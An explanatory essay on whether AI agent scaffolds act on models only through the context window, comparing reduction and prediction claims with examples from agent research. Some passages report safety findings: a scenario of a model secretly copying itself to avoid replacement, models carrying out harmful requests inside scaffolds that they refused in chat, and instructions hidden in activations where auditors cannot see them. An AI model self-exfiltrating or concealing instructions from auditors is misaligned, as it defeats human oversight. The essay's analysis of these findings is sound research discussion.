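# The argument that AI agent scaffolds act only through the context window

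## What a scaffold does, and how the argument runs

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task over many steps, while ordinary software feeds it information and acts on its output. Coding agents are the most familiar kind. When a person asks for a bug fix, the system opens files, runs tests, edits code and reports back. The software around the model is called a scaffold or, in many papers, a harness. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known commercial examples. The model, the scaffold and the environment they act in (such as a code repository or a browser) make up an agent system.

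Much of what researchers have learned about how training shapes AI concerns the model by itself. One argument, if sound, would let them apply that knowledge to agents. According to this argument, a scaffold can affect a model only by choosing the text the model receives, so an agent is just the model running on particular texts, and studying the model is enough. The argument conflates two claims, and a person can accept the first while rejecting the second. The reduction claim is that an agent system's behavior is the model's behavior on some set of inputs. The prediction claim is that studying the model, without running the system, is enough to predict what the system will do.

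### What a language model computes

A language model is a trained network that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Everything the model receives in one call is the context, c. The continuation is the output, y, and p(y | c) is the probability of y given c. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Virtual Machinations*, an article that treats language models as a kind of computer, describes the core operation as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token.

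Longer outputs come from repetition. Software draws one token from the distribution, attaches it to the text and applies the function again. If an output consists of the tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, its probability is a product:

p(y | c) = p(w₁ | c) × p(w₂ | c, w₁) × p(w₃ | c, w₁, w₂) × …

A first token with probability 0.8, followed by a second with probability 0.5 given the first, makes a two-token output with probability 0.4.

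The weights, the numbers inside the network, determine these probabilities. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. A model is therefore the same function after answering a thousand questions as it was before the first, and nothing from one call reaches the next unless something puts it back into the context. Chat products seem to remember how a conversation began because their software resends the conversation with each new message. The context window is the largest number of tokens one call can use, including the output.

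A scaffold is the software that builds each context, carries out the model's outputs and decides when to stop. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, calls the word fuzzy and notes that it usually excludes code that alters the model's internals. That rules out fine-tuning (further training on new data) and activation steering (changing the network's internal signals while it runs). The argument's claim that "the scaffold does not touch the weights" is therefore true partly by definition. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, active management of what enters and leaves the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions, such as a spending limit or an automatic check.

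### Four turns of a coding agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists, in order, what goes into the context of OpenAI's coding agent. The invented example below follows that pattern. A user's function for reading prices crashes on numbers with a comma, and the system needs four model calls to repair it.

| Turn | What the context contains | The model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool description: "shell: runs a command and returns its output." Instructions: "You are a coding agent. Fix what the user reports." Permissions: "You may edit files in /shop." Memory note: "From an earlier session: run the tests with `pytest -q`." Location: "/shop." Request: "parse_price crashes on 1,200. Please fix it." | A request to run `cat prices.py` |
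| 2 | All of turn 1's context and output, then the tool result: `def parse_price(s): return float(s)` | A request to run `pytest -q` |
| 3 | All of turn 2's context and output, then the tool result: `ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1,200'` and `1 failed`. Then a message from a second agent: "The checkout page also calls parse_price. Keep the result a float." | A request to change the line to `return float(s.replace(",", ""))` and run the tests again |
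| 4 | All of turn 3's context and output, then the tool result: `1 passed` | "parse_price now accepts numbers with commas." |

The final output requests no tool, so the scaffold shows it to the user and stops.

The model's first output is a string of characters that names a command. The scaffold recognizes the string, runs the command and pastes the result into the next context, so the model never opens a file itself. For the model, the "memory" is one more line of text, which the scaffold saved to disk after an earlier session and copied into the context. Without that line, the second output might well have been a different test command. The second agent is another model with its own contexts, and its message reaches the first model the same way the test failure does. AISafety.info describes two models that work on a problem together and exchange their reasoning in English, and counts people's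 ability to inspect such exchanges as a benefit of scaffolds.

Each context in the table begins with the entire previous context. Bolin reports that Codex deliberately resends the full history with every request to keep requests stateless, meaning that the server needs no record of earlier ones. The total amount of data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. To limit computation, the provider stores the intermediate results for the unchanged part of the context, a technique called prompt caching. The cache saves work but does not act as memory inside the model, because the server would get the same intermediate results (up to rounding) if it recomputed them from the same text.

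When the history exceeds a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. The model still receives everything through the context, but part of what compaction returns is an encrypted item rather than readable text. This is one of several complications for the claim that text is the only channel.

### The argument in numbered steps

With the loop in view, the argument goes as follows.

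1. The weights stay fixed while the agent runs.
2. The scaffold reaches the model only through the context c.
3. So each output depends on the scaffold only through c.
4. So the system's behavior is the model's behavior on some input distribution, that is, on contexts that occur with certain frequencies. This is the reduction claim.
5. So the science of models covers agents. This is the prediction claim.

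Papers on agents routinely write the early steps into their definitions. *Self-Harness* (2026), which describes scaffolds that a model revises for itself, holds the model's parameters fixed throughout and lets only the surrounding software change. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, put the whole loop into symbols. Let s be the state of the run at some turn: the history so far, the files, the plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. In slightly adapted notation, the scaffold repeats three operations:

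- it builds a context from the state, c = C(s);
- it obtains an output y drawn from p(y | c);
- it carries out y with an update procedure U, which returns an observation o and a new state s′.

A trajectory is the record of a full run, with its contexts, outputs, actions and observations in order. Its probability, from a given starting state, is a product with two factors for every turn:

p(y | c) × U(o, s′ | s, y)

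The first factor belongs to the model and the second to the scaffold and the environment. The state s influences the output only through C(s), which is step 3 in symbols. Even if two scaffolds share no code, the model's next output has the same distribution under both whenever they give it the same context. Wang and colleagues allow U to make model calls of its own, for instance to summarize old history, but this doesn't affect the point, because those calls also apply the same function to a context. The definition assumes step 2, as definitions may, and provides no argument for it.

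Step 4 follows from tallying contexts. If we run the system many times on some kind of task and record every context that occurs, the contexts and their frequencies form an input distribution. Every output the system produced was a draw from p at one of those contexts.

Step 4 can be true alongside recent writing on agents that seems to contradict it. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, argue that an agent's quality emerges from the interaction of model, software, task and evaluation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), in a section headed "The harness is part of the causal system", argues that a benchmark score cannot belong to the weights alone if a redesigned interface changes what the same class of model achieves. Both can be right, because the scaffold can cause a great deal while affecting the model only by choosing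 c. A defender of the reduction claim should readily agree that this choice makes an enormous difference.

The full chain from 1 to 5 seems to have no standard published statement. People assume it more often than they defend it, so the wording above is not quoted from any source. The closest published claim is a hypothesis in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) that a suitable scaffold can turn a task unlike anything in the model's training into a set of calls that are each familiar. One method keeps a long document outside the context and gives the model slices of it. Another passes pieces of the task to sub-agents, which are further model calls that start from fresh contexts. Scaffolds that append everything, as in the table above, have the opposite effect, because the history the model receives becomes longer and less familiar as the run goes on.

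If the hypothesis is right, knowing how a model handles short, familiar texts might help a lot in predicting how a well-designed agent behaves. But this would be because of the agent's design, so the prediction would have to take the scaffold into account. Familiarity is also loosely defined. According to a footnote, "in-distribution" covers any prompt to which a model can reasonably respond. On that reading, saying that a call was familiar comes close to saying that it went well, so familiarity explains little about why it went well.

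### From reduction to prediction

The gap between step 4 and step 5 is larger than it looks. Step 4 states that for every scaffold and task there exists some input distribution on which the model's behavior is the system's behavior, but it does not identify that distribution. To predict the system's behavior, a researcher needs to know, before the run, roughly which contexts will occur and how the model responds to contexts of that kind. Step 4 provides neither. The contexts are the harder of the two to know in advance, because many of them contain the system's own earlier outputs.

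A spreadsheet shows how much the two claims can differ. Every figure in a company's accounts may come from a processor that adds and multiplies, so the accounts are literally the processor's behavior on some inputs. Yet an engineer who knows everything about the processor still cannot say whether the company made a profit. The prediction claim is more plausible for language models because, unlike processors, they have dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, that show up across many inputs. How far those dispositions persist in the contexts agents encounter is an empirical question.

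"The science of models" in step 5 could mean several things. The most relevant here is training-time science, the study of how data, scale and optimization shape a model. It has three main branches, and an example from each illustrates what would have to carry over.

Scaling laws relate a model's size and training data to its performance. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a well-known one, L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ. Here L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from several hundred training runs. The law implies that a developer with a larger computing budget should increase N and D at about the same rate.

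Research on training dynamics studies how a model changes during training. Also in 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, small mechanisms that continue a pattern from earlier in the same context. In their models, these heads formed within a short period early in training, and during that period the models abruptly became better at using earlier text.

Generalization theory studies when success on training examples carries over to new ones. In a textbook result, a learner chooses among k candidate models using n independent examples, with errors scored between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's average error on the examples is within √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)) of its true average error. For a thousand candidates, ten thousand examples and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.023. The guarantee covers only new cases drawn from the same distribution as the examples,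 and an agent's contexts may well come from a different one.

### What rides on it

The argument matters in practice because it bears on whether findings about training stay useful for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) once developers deploy models inside agents. Suppose a laboratory learns which training data make a model honest in conversation. If the prediction claim holds, the laboratory has also learned something about every agent built on that model. If only the reduction claim holds, it has learned how p behaves in some contexts, and the agents may operate in others.

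Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue against a claim closely related to the prediction claim. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Treating the answers as evidence about agents requires an assumption they call Scaffold-generalization, that responses to such descriptions carry over to the model's behavior in real situations inside a scaffold. They contrast two inputs. The first is a short text which states that the model works at an AI company, that an email announces its replacement tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself, and then asks whether it will. The second is a set of unsummarized office messages and documents: colleagues arranging lunch, a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, a fire-safety policy, jokes about a rival laboratory, and a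 folder of deployment instructions. The second input never states the dilemma, so the model would have to infer it from the email and the folder.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young then extend the worry from testing to training. They point out that standard alignment training mostly compares two short responses to the same short input, which resembles the questionnaire far more than the office traffic. As evidence, which they call preliminary, they cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out inside a scaffold, and another in which training on human ratings made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

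None of these findings contradicts the reduction claim, because the refusal in chat and the compliance in the scaffold are both draws from the same p, at different contexts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list four differences between a bare model and an agent (inputs, outputs, continual interaction and internal processing). But by their own description, the scaffold alters the model's processing largely by constructing prompts and supplying memory, so much of the difference in internal processing is a difference in inputs. The findings count heavily against the version of the prediction claim in which a few hundred tidy questions stand in for everything else, but they don't refute the most generous version, which lets a researcher study the model on any contexts, including long and messy ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that good assessments have to test agents in realistic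 scenarios, which amounts to running the system.

### Safety as a property of models, and agents as programs

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) address a related question in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can settle questions of AI safety by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never receives, so the only way to make a model refuse to write all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. They conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

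Narayanan and Kapoor use "context" to mean the setting in which somebody uses the model, not the contents of the context window. Their example still depends on step 3. A marketer and a criminal can send the model the same c, and because the output depends only on c, both get the same distribution of emails, even though one use is harmless and the other is a crime. So the essay relies on something close to the reduction claim to show that complete knowledge of the model's outputs would not settle whether a use is harmful. The conclusion is strongest for misuse, its main subject. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents and adversarial inputs, and they allow exceptions for content that is objectionable whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also say that aligning models is not useless.

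Cullen O'Keefe replied that May in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), granting that the essay made important points but objecting that its claim was too broad. He argued that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that it takes skill to tell which belong where. The two texts disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions. They also address somewhat different questions. O'Keefe asks where an intervention does some good, and a measure can do good at the model level even if nobody could certify the finished system by examining the model alone. Neither text addresses whether someone could predict an agent's behavior by studying its model.

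A third view takes the whole program as the object to study and treats the model as one of its parts, though an unusually capable and unreliable one. *Scaffolded LLMs*, a forum post about the risks of such systems, uses a definition in which a program wraps around a model and chains together many individual calls. AISafety.info offers an alternative wording, that a scaffold is any structure that calls a model as a subroutine, meaning a piece of code that a larger program uses for one part of its work. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that programs constantly call on the operating system to open files or display windows, yet nobody describes a program as an operating-system call with extras.

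The program view has some experimental support. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports tests on two small domains, strings of correctly nested brackets and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, chosen because researchers can train a model for them from scratch and control how hard the test problems are. The researchers trained a single model to reproduce what a scaffold did by repeatedly calling a base model of the same size and type. The single model still performed substantially worse than the scaffold, particularly on problems unlike those in training. The proposed explanation is that a model may be able to carry out every step of a procedure but be too small to represent the whole procedure, or may need more reasoning steps than it has.

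These are toy models on formal puzzles, and a student's failure to learn something is weaker evidence than a proof that it could not. Still, the result is a problem for a loose reading of step 4. Every call the teacher made was the base model's behavior on some context, as the reduction claim requires, but a model of that size did not reproduce the full computation by itself. "The model's behavior on some input distribution" therefore has to mean a series of calls in which a program decides what each call receives from the ones before, and a full description of that series includes the program.

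## What a scaffold does besides filling the context

Step 2 of the argument, that the scaffold reaches the model only through the context, is a claim about probabilities. Let h stand for the scaffold. The premise is that, for every context c, output y and scaffold h,

p(y | c, h) = p(y | c)

Statisticians call this conditional independence. To someone who already knows c, learning which scaffold sent it gives no further information about the output.

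*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in the language of control engineering and builds the premise into its formal setup. A researcher could also test the premise by sending the same text many times through two scaffolds and comparing the outputs. If the two distributions differ, something other than the text affected the outputs.

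There are several known ways for that to happen.

| What the software changes | Why the same text gets different outputs | What the premise needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | Software draws from a sharper or flatter version of p | Count the setting as an input |
| Constrained decoding | Software forbids some tokens | Count the rule as an input |
| Choice among models | A different network responds | Count the choice as an input |
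| Shared internal caches | The model starts from another agent's stored computation | Let inputs include internal states |
| Edits to activations | Software alters the signals between layers | Let inputs include the edit |
| Server batching | Rounding errors vary with the load | Count the server's condition as an input, or as noise |
| Weight updates during use | The network itself changes | The fixed-model premise fails |

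### Settings that travel with the request

A request to a model usually contains settings as well as text. One setting is the temperature, T, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

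*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with the prompt "Once upon a time,". Greedy decoding continues with a young girl in a small village, while freer sampling produces rivers that run backwards. In an agent, the same setting can determine whether a tool call works. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Dream, a diffusion model, on a function-calling test fell from 63.9% at temperature 0 to 22.3% at temperature 1. Diffusion models fill in tokens in a flexible order instead of from left to right, so the size of the drop may be different for ordinary models.

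Constrained decoding restricts which tokens the model may produce. At each step, software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. Developers use it to guarantee that an output is valid JSON (a common data format) or names a real tool. If a model puts 0.7 on "none", 0.2 on "search" and 0.1 on "email", a rule that permits only tool names leaves "search" at 0.67 and "email" at 0.33. The agent then calls a tool every time, although the model's most likely answer was to call nothing. According to *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), such a list is most likely to remove the option of naming no tool. A constraint can also stop an agent from calling tools at all. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a JSON rule applied throughout generation blocks the tags that some agents use to call them.

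Masking invalid tokens at each step also differs from discarding invalid outputs and retrying, even when both scaffolds send the same context and enforce the same rule. Suppose a model begins with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and its next token is valid 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. A scaffold that discards invalid outputs and retries gets A in 10% of its valid outputs. A scaffold that masks invalid tokens gets A in 50%, because it forces a valid token after A. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that, in general, masking divides the weight of each valid output by the product of the total probabilities the model gave to allowed tokens at each step. Masking therefore favors outputs that the model would probably have made invalid without it.

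A scaffold can also send different steps to different models, for example routine ones to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) lists model choices and inference policies as one component of an agentic application. It focuses on how they affect cost and speed, but the choice of model also affects behavior, since each model has its own p.

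Adding the settings to the premise easily fixes all of this. Let k stand for the settings, including which model receives the request. The premise then concerns p(y | c, k), and it holds if the scaffold has no further influence once c and k are known. This changes little, because a researcher who studies the model alone can choose the same temperature and load the same rule. Wang and colleagues instead count the sampling fields as part of the scaffold. Either approach works, but a claim that two systems gave a model "the same input" has to cover the settings as well as the text.

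### Internal states as inputs

Cases where software passes the model something other than text are harder. As a transformer (the standard network design for language models) processes a text, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token at each layer and uses them to process later tokens. Providers save this store, called the KV cache, in prompt caching, which is consistent with the premise.

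In some multi-agent systems, one agent passes its KV cache to the next instead of writing a message. *KVMARK* (2026), a paper on protecting such handoffs from tampering, explains that this works when the agents share an architecture, because the sender's stored numbers then fit the receiver's layers. The receiver continues as though it had computed them itself. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which the earlier ones "reason" by generating internal vectors without converting them to words. They add the results to a growing cache, and only the last agent writes text.

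No text corresponds to those vectors, so a server cannot recompute this cache from a transcript. Joining two caches causes a related problem. *Agent Primitives* (2026) attaches one agent's cache to the cache of another agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) and renumbers the positions so the model can use them as one sequence. Because each agent computed its part separately, the later part was not processed in light of the earlier part, as it would be in a continuous text. The combined cache therefore generally differs from the cache of any single text.

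Such handoffs can change results. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) compared agents that exchanged text with agents that exchanged full caches, using the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same 65 records. The text version got 15 records exactly right (23.1%) and the cache version got 22 (33.8%). A gap of seven records is weak evidence that caches work better in general, but agents can clearly pass information this way. The encrypted item that Codex receives after compaction may be another such handoff. If it decrypts to text, it is part of c even though outsiders can't read it, but if it holds internal states, it belongs with the caches.

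Software can also edit a model's activations, the signals that pass between its layers, while the model generates text. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that does this for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Each request can override the layers, direction and strength of the edit, much as it can set the temperature. AISafety.info's definition of a scaffold excludes activation steering, but if developers can move a scaffold's instructions from the text into the activations, that exclusion does little to settle whether scaffolds act only through the context window.

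Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Harness*, did exactly this. For one type of instruction, such as "break the task into numbered steps", they ran a model with the instruction in its context and kept its correct answers. They then trained small corrections that made the same model produce similar answers without the instruction. If x is the output of a layer, the corrected output is

x + s · α · U(φ(Dx))

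Here D and U are small trained matrices (this U is unrelated to the update procedure), φ is a simple function, α is a fixed scale and s is a strength that an operator can change at any time. The corrections amount to 0.03–0.05% of the model's parameters. The original weights stay unchanged, and the context contains none of the instruction.

In eight of ten settings that Li and colleagues preregistered, the corrections produced at least half the improvement that the written instruction had. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 66–69% on a Python programming test with the corrections, compared with 40–47% with the written instructions. A harmful instruction carried over as faithfully as a helpful one. An auditor who read such a system's contexts would not find the instruction.

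Activation edits are not always so effective. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction. Replacing the whole internal state across the last twelve reasoning tokens with the state from another run redirected the action in 20.8% of cases. Much of the difference from Li and colleagues' results may be because they trained a correction for every layer, while this experiment edited a short stretch of reasoning.

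Server batching has subtler effects. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which varies with load, can change the order of the additions. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) found that running a prompt alone, instead of in a batch of 50, changed the most likely token for 1.0% of prompts. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says this variation in load is the main reason nearly all model services give inconsistent outputs.

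A single different token can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same prompts with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was more likely by 0.01 percentage points. Across these combinations, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. On a larger mathematics test, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic instead of a common 16-bit format.

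Another solution keeps the order of the additions the same for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building this into SGLang, another serving program. Without such a fix, a defender of the premise can treat the rounding as noise and let p stand for the average over it. This is reasonable when other customers' traffic sets the batch size, since the noise then doesn't depend on the scaffold. It's less reasonable when the scaffold changes the load itself by launching fifty sub-agents at once.

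The premise can still hold in all of these cases if "input" means all the text, settings and internal states delivered to the model for a call. Let x stand for this wider input. A defender could make the premise empty by labeling any counterexample an "input". A sensible limit is to count only what a researcher could record and supply to the model in a test without the rest of the system. A temperature setting, a cache and a fixed activation edit all qualify, though the last two require access that commercial providers rarely give.

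### Weights that change during the run

Some systems train the network while it is in use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) begins with a simple version, in which the network takes a small training step after each token of the context:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Wₜ are the weights after token t, ℓₜ is the error in predicting that token, ∇ℓₜ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of each step. By the end of the context, the network has trained on all of it.

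This contradicts step 1 of the argument, that the weights stay fixed, but it may not weaken the conclusion much. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the slow parameters, which stay fixed during use, from fast weights that belong to one sequence. If the fast weights start from the same values in every new context and only that context's tokens change them, the output distribution is still a function of c. The argument needs only the weaker premise that a call leaves no change in the model that affects later calls.

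Memory stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model, fails even that weaker condition. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses an adapter in place of written notes. When its context fills up, the agent writes question-and-answer pairs about what has happened so far. The software trains the adapter on those pairs and then clears the history, carrying no text memory forward. Later outputs come from the weights θ₀ + Δₜ, where θ₀ are the original weights and Δₜ is the adapter at that point in the run. Ren and colleagues note that setting Δₜ to zero throughout gives an ordinary agent whose memory is text.

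The same context can give this agent different output distributions before and after an update, and the text that caused the difference is gone. Ren and colleagues report that this method gets better results than summaries or retrieved notes on four groups of tasks, using models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. *RPMem* (2026) surveys several other systems that keep memory in adapters, including some in which a second network turns a document into an adapter in a single pass.

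An adapter and an activation edit are closely related mathematically, as Li and colleagues point out about their own method, so a defender of the argument has some reason to call Δₜ one more input. But the two differ importantly in when they are created. A developer can finish an activation edit before deployment, and a researcher can then study the model with the edit in place. The adapter in Ren and colleagues' system doesn't exist until the run produces it, and its content depends on what happened in the run. The original argument therefore applies to such a system only between updates. Excluding weight updates from the definition of "scaffold" lets step 2 stand as worded, but people can still build and deploy these agents.

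### From words to actions

The full definition of a scaffold from Wang and colleagues includes three procedures: C builds the context, U carries out the model's output, and T decides whether to stop. Step 2 concerns only C, which runs before the model produces an output. A scaffold could satisfy Step 2 perfectly and still shape the system's behavior through U and T, which run afterward. Wang and colleagues also count retry rules and output limits as part of the scaffold. In their medical tests, the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

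Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, give a formula for the conversion of outputs into actions. They define an action as an executed operation together with its arguments, such as clicking a particular button. Let d be the scaffold's decoder, the code that turns a string into an action. Then the probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = Σ p(y | C(s)), summed over all outputs y for which d(y; s) = a

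The probability of an action is the sum of the model's probabilities for every output that the scaffold would turn into that action. For example, a JSON object and a line of code can both issue the same database query, so both count toward that query's probability. Because the sum depends on the decoder, which turns outputs into actions, as well as on the context, Mu and colleagues conclude that "fixed weights do not fix the semantic policy", meaning the probabilities of actions rather than strings.

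Scaffolds can produce different results even when the model, the context and the distribution over words are the same. In a hypothetical case, an agent is tidying a project, and its model has a 60% chance of outputting a JSON command to delete an old folder, a 25% chance of outputting the command as a line of code, and a 15% chance of writing "I suggest deleting the old folder." A scaffold that accepts both command formats deletes the folder 85% of the time, and one that accepts only JSON deletes it 60% of the time. A third scaffold runs every command on a disposable copy of the project, so it never deletes the real folder.

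The remaining 40% of outputs in the JSON-only scaffold are invalid strings, which still need an interpretation. Mu and colleagues map each invalid string to an explicit failure or recovery action, and they warn that discarding unexplained outputs changes the policy being measured. A researcher who counted only valid outputs in the example would report that the agent deletes the folder 100% of the time. For scaffolds that prevent invalid strings through constrained decoding, *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) calculates action probabilities after masking, because the masked distribution determines what reaches the environment.

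### Ten tries at the same context

Step 4 of the argument describes a system's behavior as the model's behavior on some input distribution. What a scaffold does with the model's outputs is a problem for this wording, even if the contexts never vary.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a particular task from a context c. One scaffold sends c once and reports the result. A second sends the same c up to ten times, with no record of earlier attempts, and runs each output through a checker that never makes a mistake. It stops at the first correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the second system succeeds with probability

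1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Researchers call this quantity Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds. Every model call in both systems receives exactly c, so their input distributions are identical, yet one system succeeds 10% of the time and the other 65%. The model produces the same distribution over answers in both, so the difference comes from the loop, the checker and the stopping rule.

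The size of the gain depends on whether the attempts vary and whether the 10% applies to this particular task. At temperature 0, all ten attempts would be the same apart from rounding effects, so the success rate would stay near its original level. If the 10% is an average over a set in which the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, further attempts add nothing.

The checker matters just as much. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also one in ten wrong answers. On each attempt, the system has a 10% chance of reporting a correct answer, a 9% chance of reporting a wrong one and an 81% chance of rejecting the answer. Over ten attempts, it reports a correct answer about 46% of the time, reports a wrong one about 42% of the time and runs out of attempts the other 12% of the time. Finding out how often this system gives people wrong answers would require studying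 the checker.

Many checkers are ordinary programs, such as a test suite or a proof verifier, and never call a model. Checkers are also often models, and a defender of the original wording might point out that their calls have their own contexts, which appear in the input distribution. But a list of contexts and their frequencies does not record what the scaffold does with the verdict.

### The repaired reduction claim

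The full description of a run has to include both sides of the model call. Start from state s₀ and let C return the wider input x: text, settings and any internal states. For a run that stops after n turns, the probability of the trajectory is

P(trajectory | s₀) = ∏ p(yₜ | xₜ) × U(oₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, yₜ), with xₜ = C(sₜ)

The product runs over turns t = 0 to n − 1, and T must return "continue" before each turn and "stop" after the last. The U terms include what the decoder does with each output.

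When a summary or check requires another call to the model, Wang and colleagues include that call in U, which mixes the two kinds of term. Mu and colleagues treat every call to the model under study as a separate decision. Their method is better for this purpose because it gives each call its own p term and leaves only ordinary software and the outside world in U.

The formula supports a corrected version of the reduction claim, which is that the model's response to every possible input, the scaffold's code and the environment together determine the probability of every trajectory, though not which one will occur. If the run updates the weights, the state also has to include the current adapter, and the model's responses have to be specified for every adapter the run might produce.

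This version is much safer than the original, partly because it claims less, but it still implies that training affects a system's behavior only through p, at least when the weights stay fixed. If two models responded identically to every input, they would be interchangeable inside any scaffold, however differently their developers had trained them. The claim also implies that any surprising behavior by an agent must come from p, the code and the environment, combined over many turns, and not from an extra ingredient that appears when they run together.

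Stability, meaning that a run does not on average move away from its goal, depends on both the model and the scaffold, as the product of p terms and U terms would suggest. Zhang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion, from a similar description, that stability is a property of the scaffold and not of the model. Their own definition doesn't support this, because it compares the current state with the expected next state, which depends on the model's output as well as on how the scaffold handles it. Under the same scaffold, a better model may recover from an error message that derails a weaker one.

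If two models run in the same scaffold and environment, a researcher can compare how likely each was to produce a recorded trajectory using only knowledge of the models. Dividing the product for one model by the product for the other cancels the U terms and leaves only the models' probabilities for the recorded outputs. *Agent Behavior Maps* uses a related idea to compare agents without running them. It scores logged actions by the probability that each agent would have chosen them. But somebody had to run a system to obtain the logs, and a new agent may soon reach situations that the logs don't contain.

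None of this establishes the prediction claim. In the example of the ten tries, a researcher who knew p perfectly would know that the model solves the task 10% of the time, but could not tell whether the system succeeds 10% or 65% of the time, because that depends on the scaffold's code. So the strict version of the claim, in which researchers study only the model, fails even in this simple case.

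A more generous version lets the researcher read the scaffold's code and learn about the environment, as long as nobody runs the whole system. In the same example, anyone who knows the 10% chance of success per attempt, the limit of ten attempts and the reliability of the checker can calculate the 65% on paper. This works only because every attempt starts from the same context. If the scaffold instead adds each failed answer and its error message to the next context, as coding agents usually do, the 10% applies only to the first attempt. The chance of success on the second depends on which wrong answer the model gave, and there may be thousands of those, each leading to a different context with its own p.

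## Experiments that keep the model and change the scaffold

A researcher can measure how much a scaffold matters by running one model inside several scaffolds on the same tasks. Most of these experiments use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, and compare the share of tasks each system solves, called its pass rate. The published gaps range from undetectable to more than 30 percentage points. Some of that variation is real, and some comes from using small task sets and running each system only once.

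Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, changing the scaffold often moves scores at least as much as changing the model. Part of their evidence is a public leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one shared scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. However, the leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, because its entries may also differ in time limits, settings and number of attempts.

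Zhang and colleagues also cite larger gaps from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compared two scaffolds on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real bugs in open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 34% with the HAL Generalist scaffold. GPT-5 Medium scored 46% and 12%. The gap was 34 points for both of these models, but nearly 48 points for a third, o4-mini.

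### Three scaffolds on GAIA

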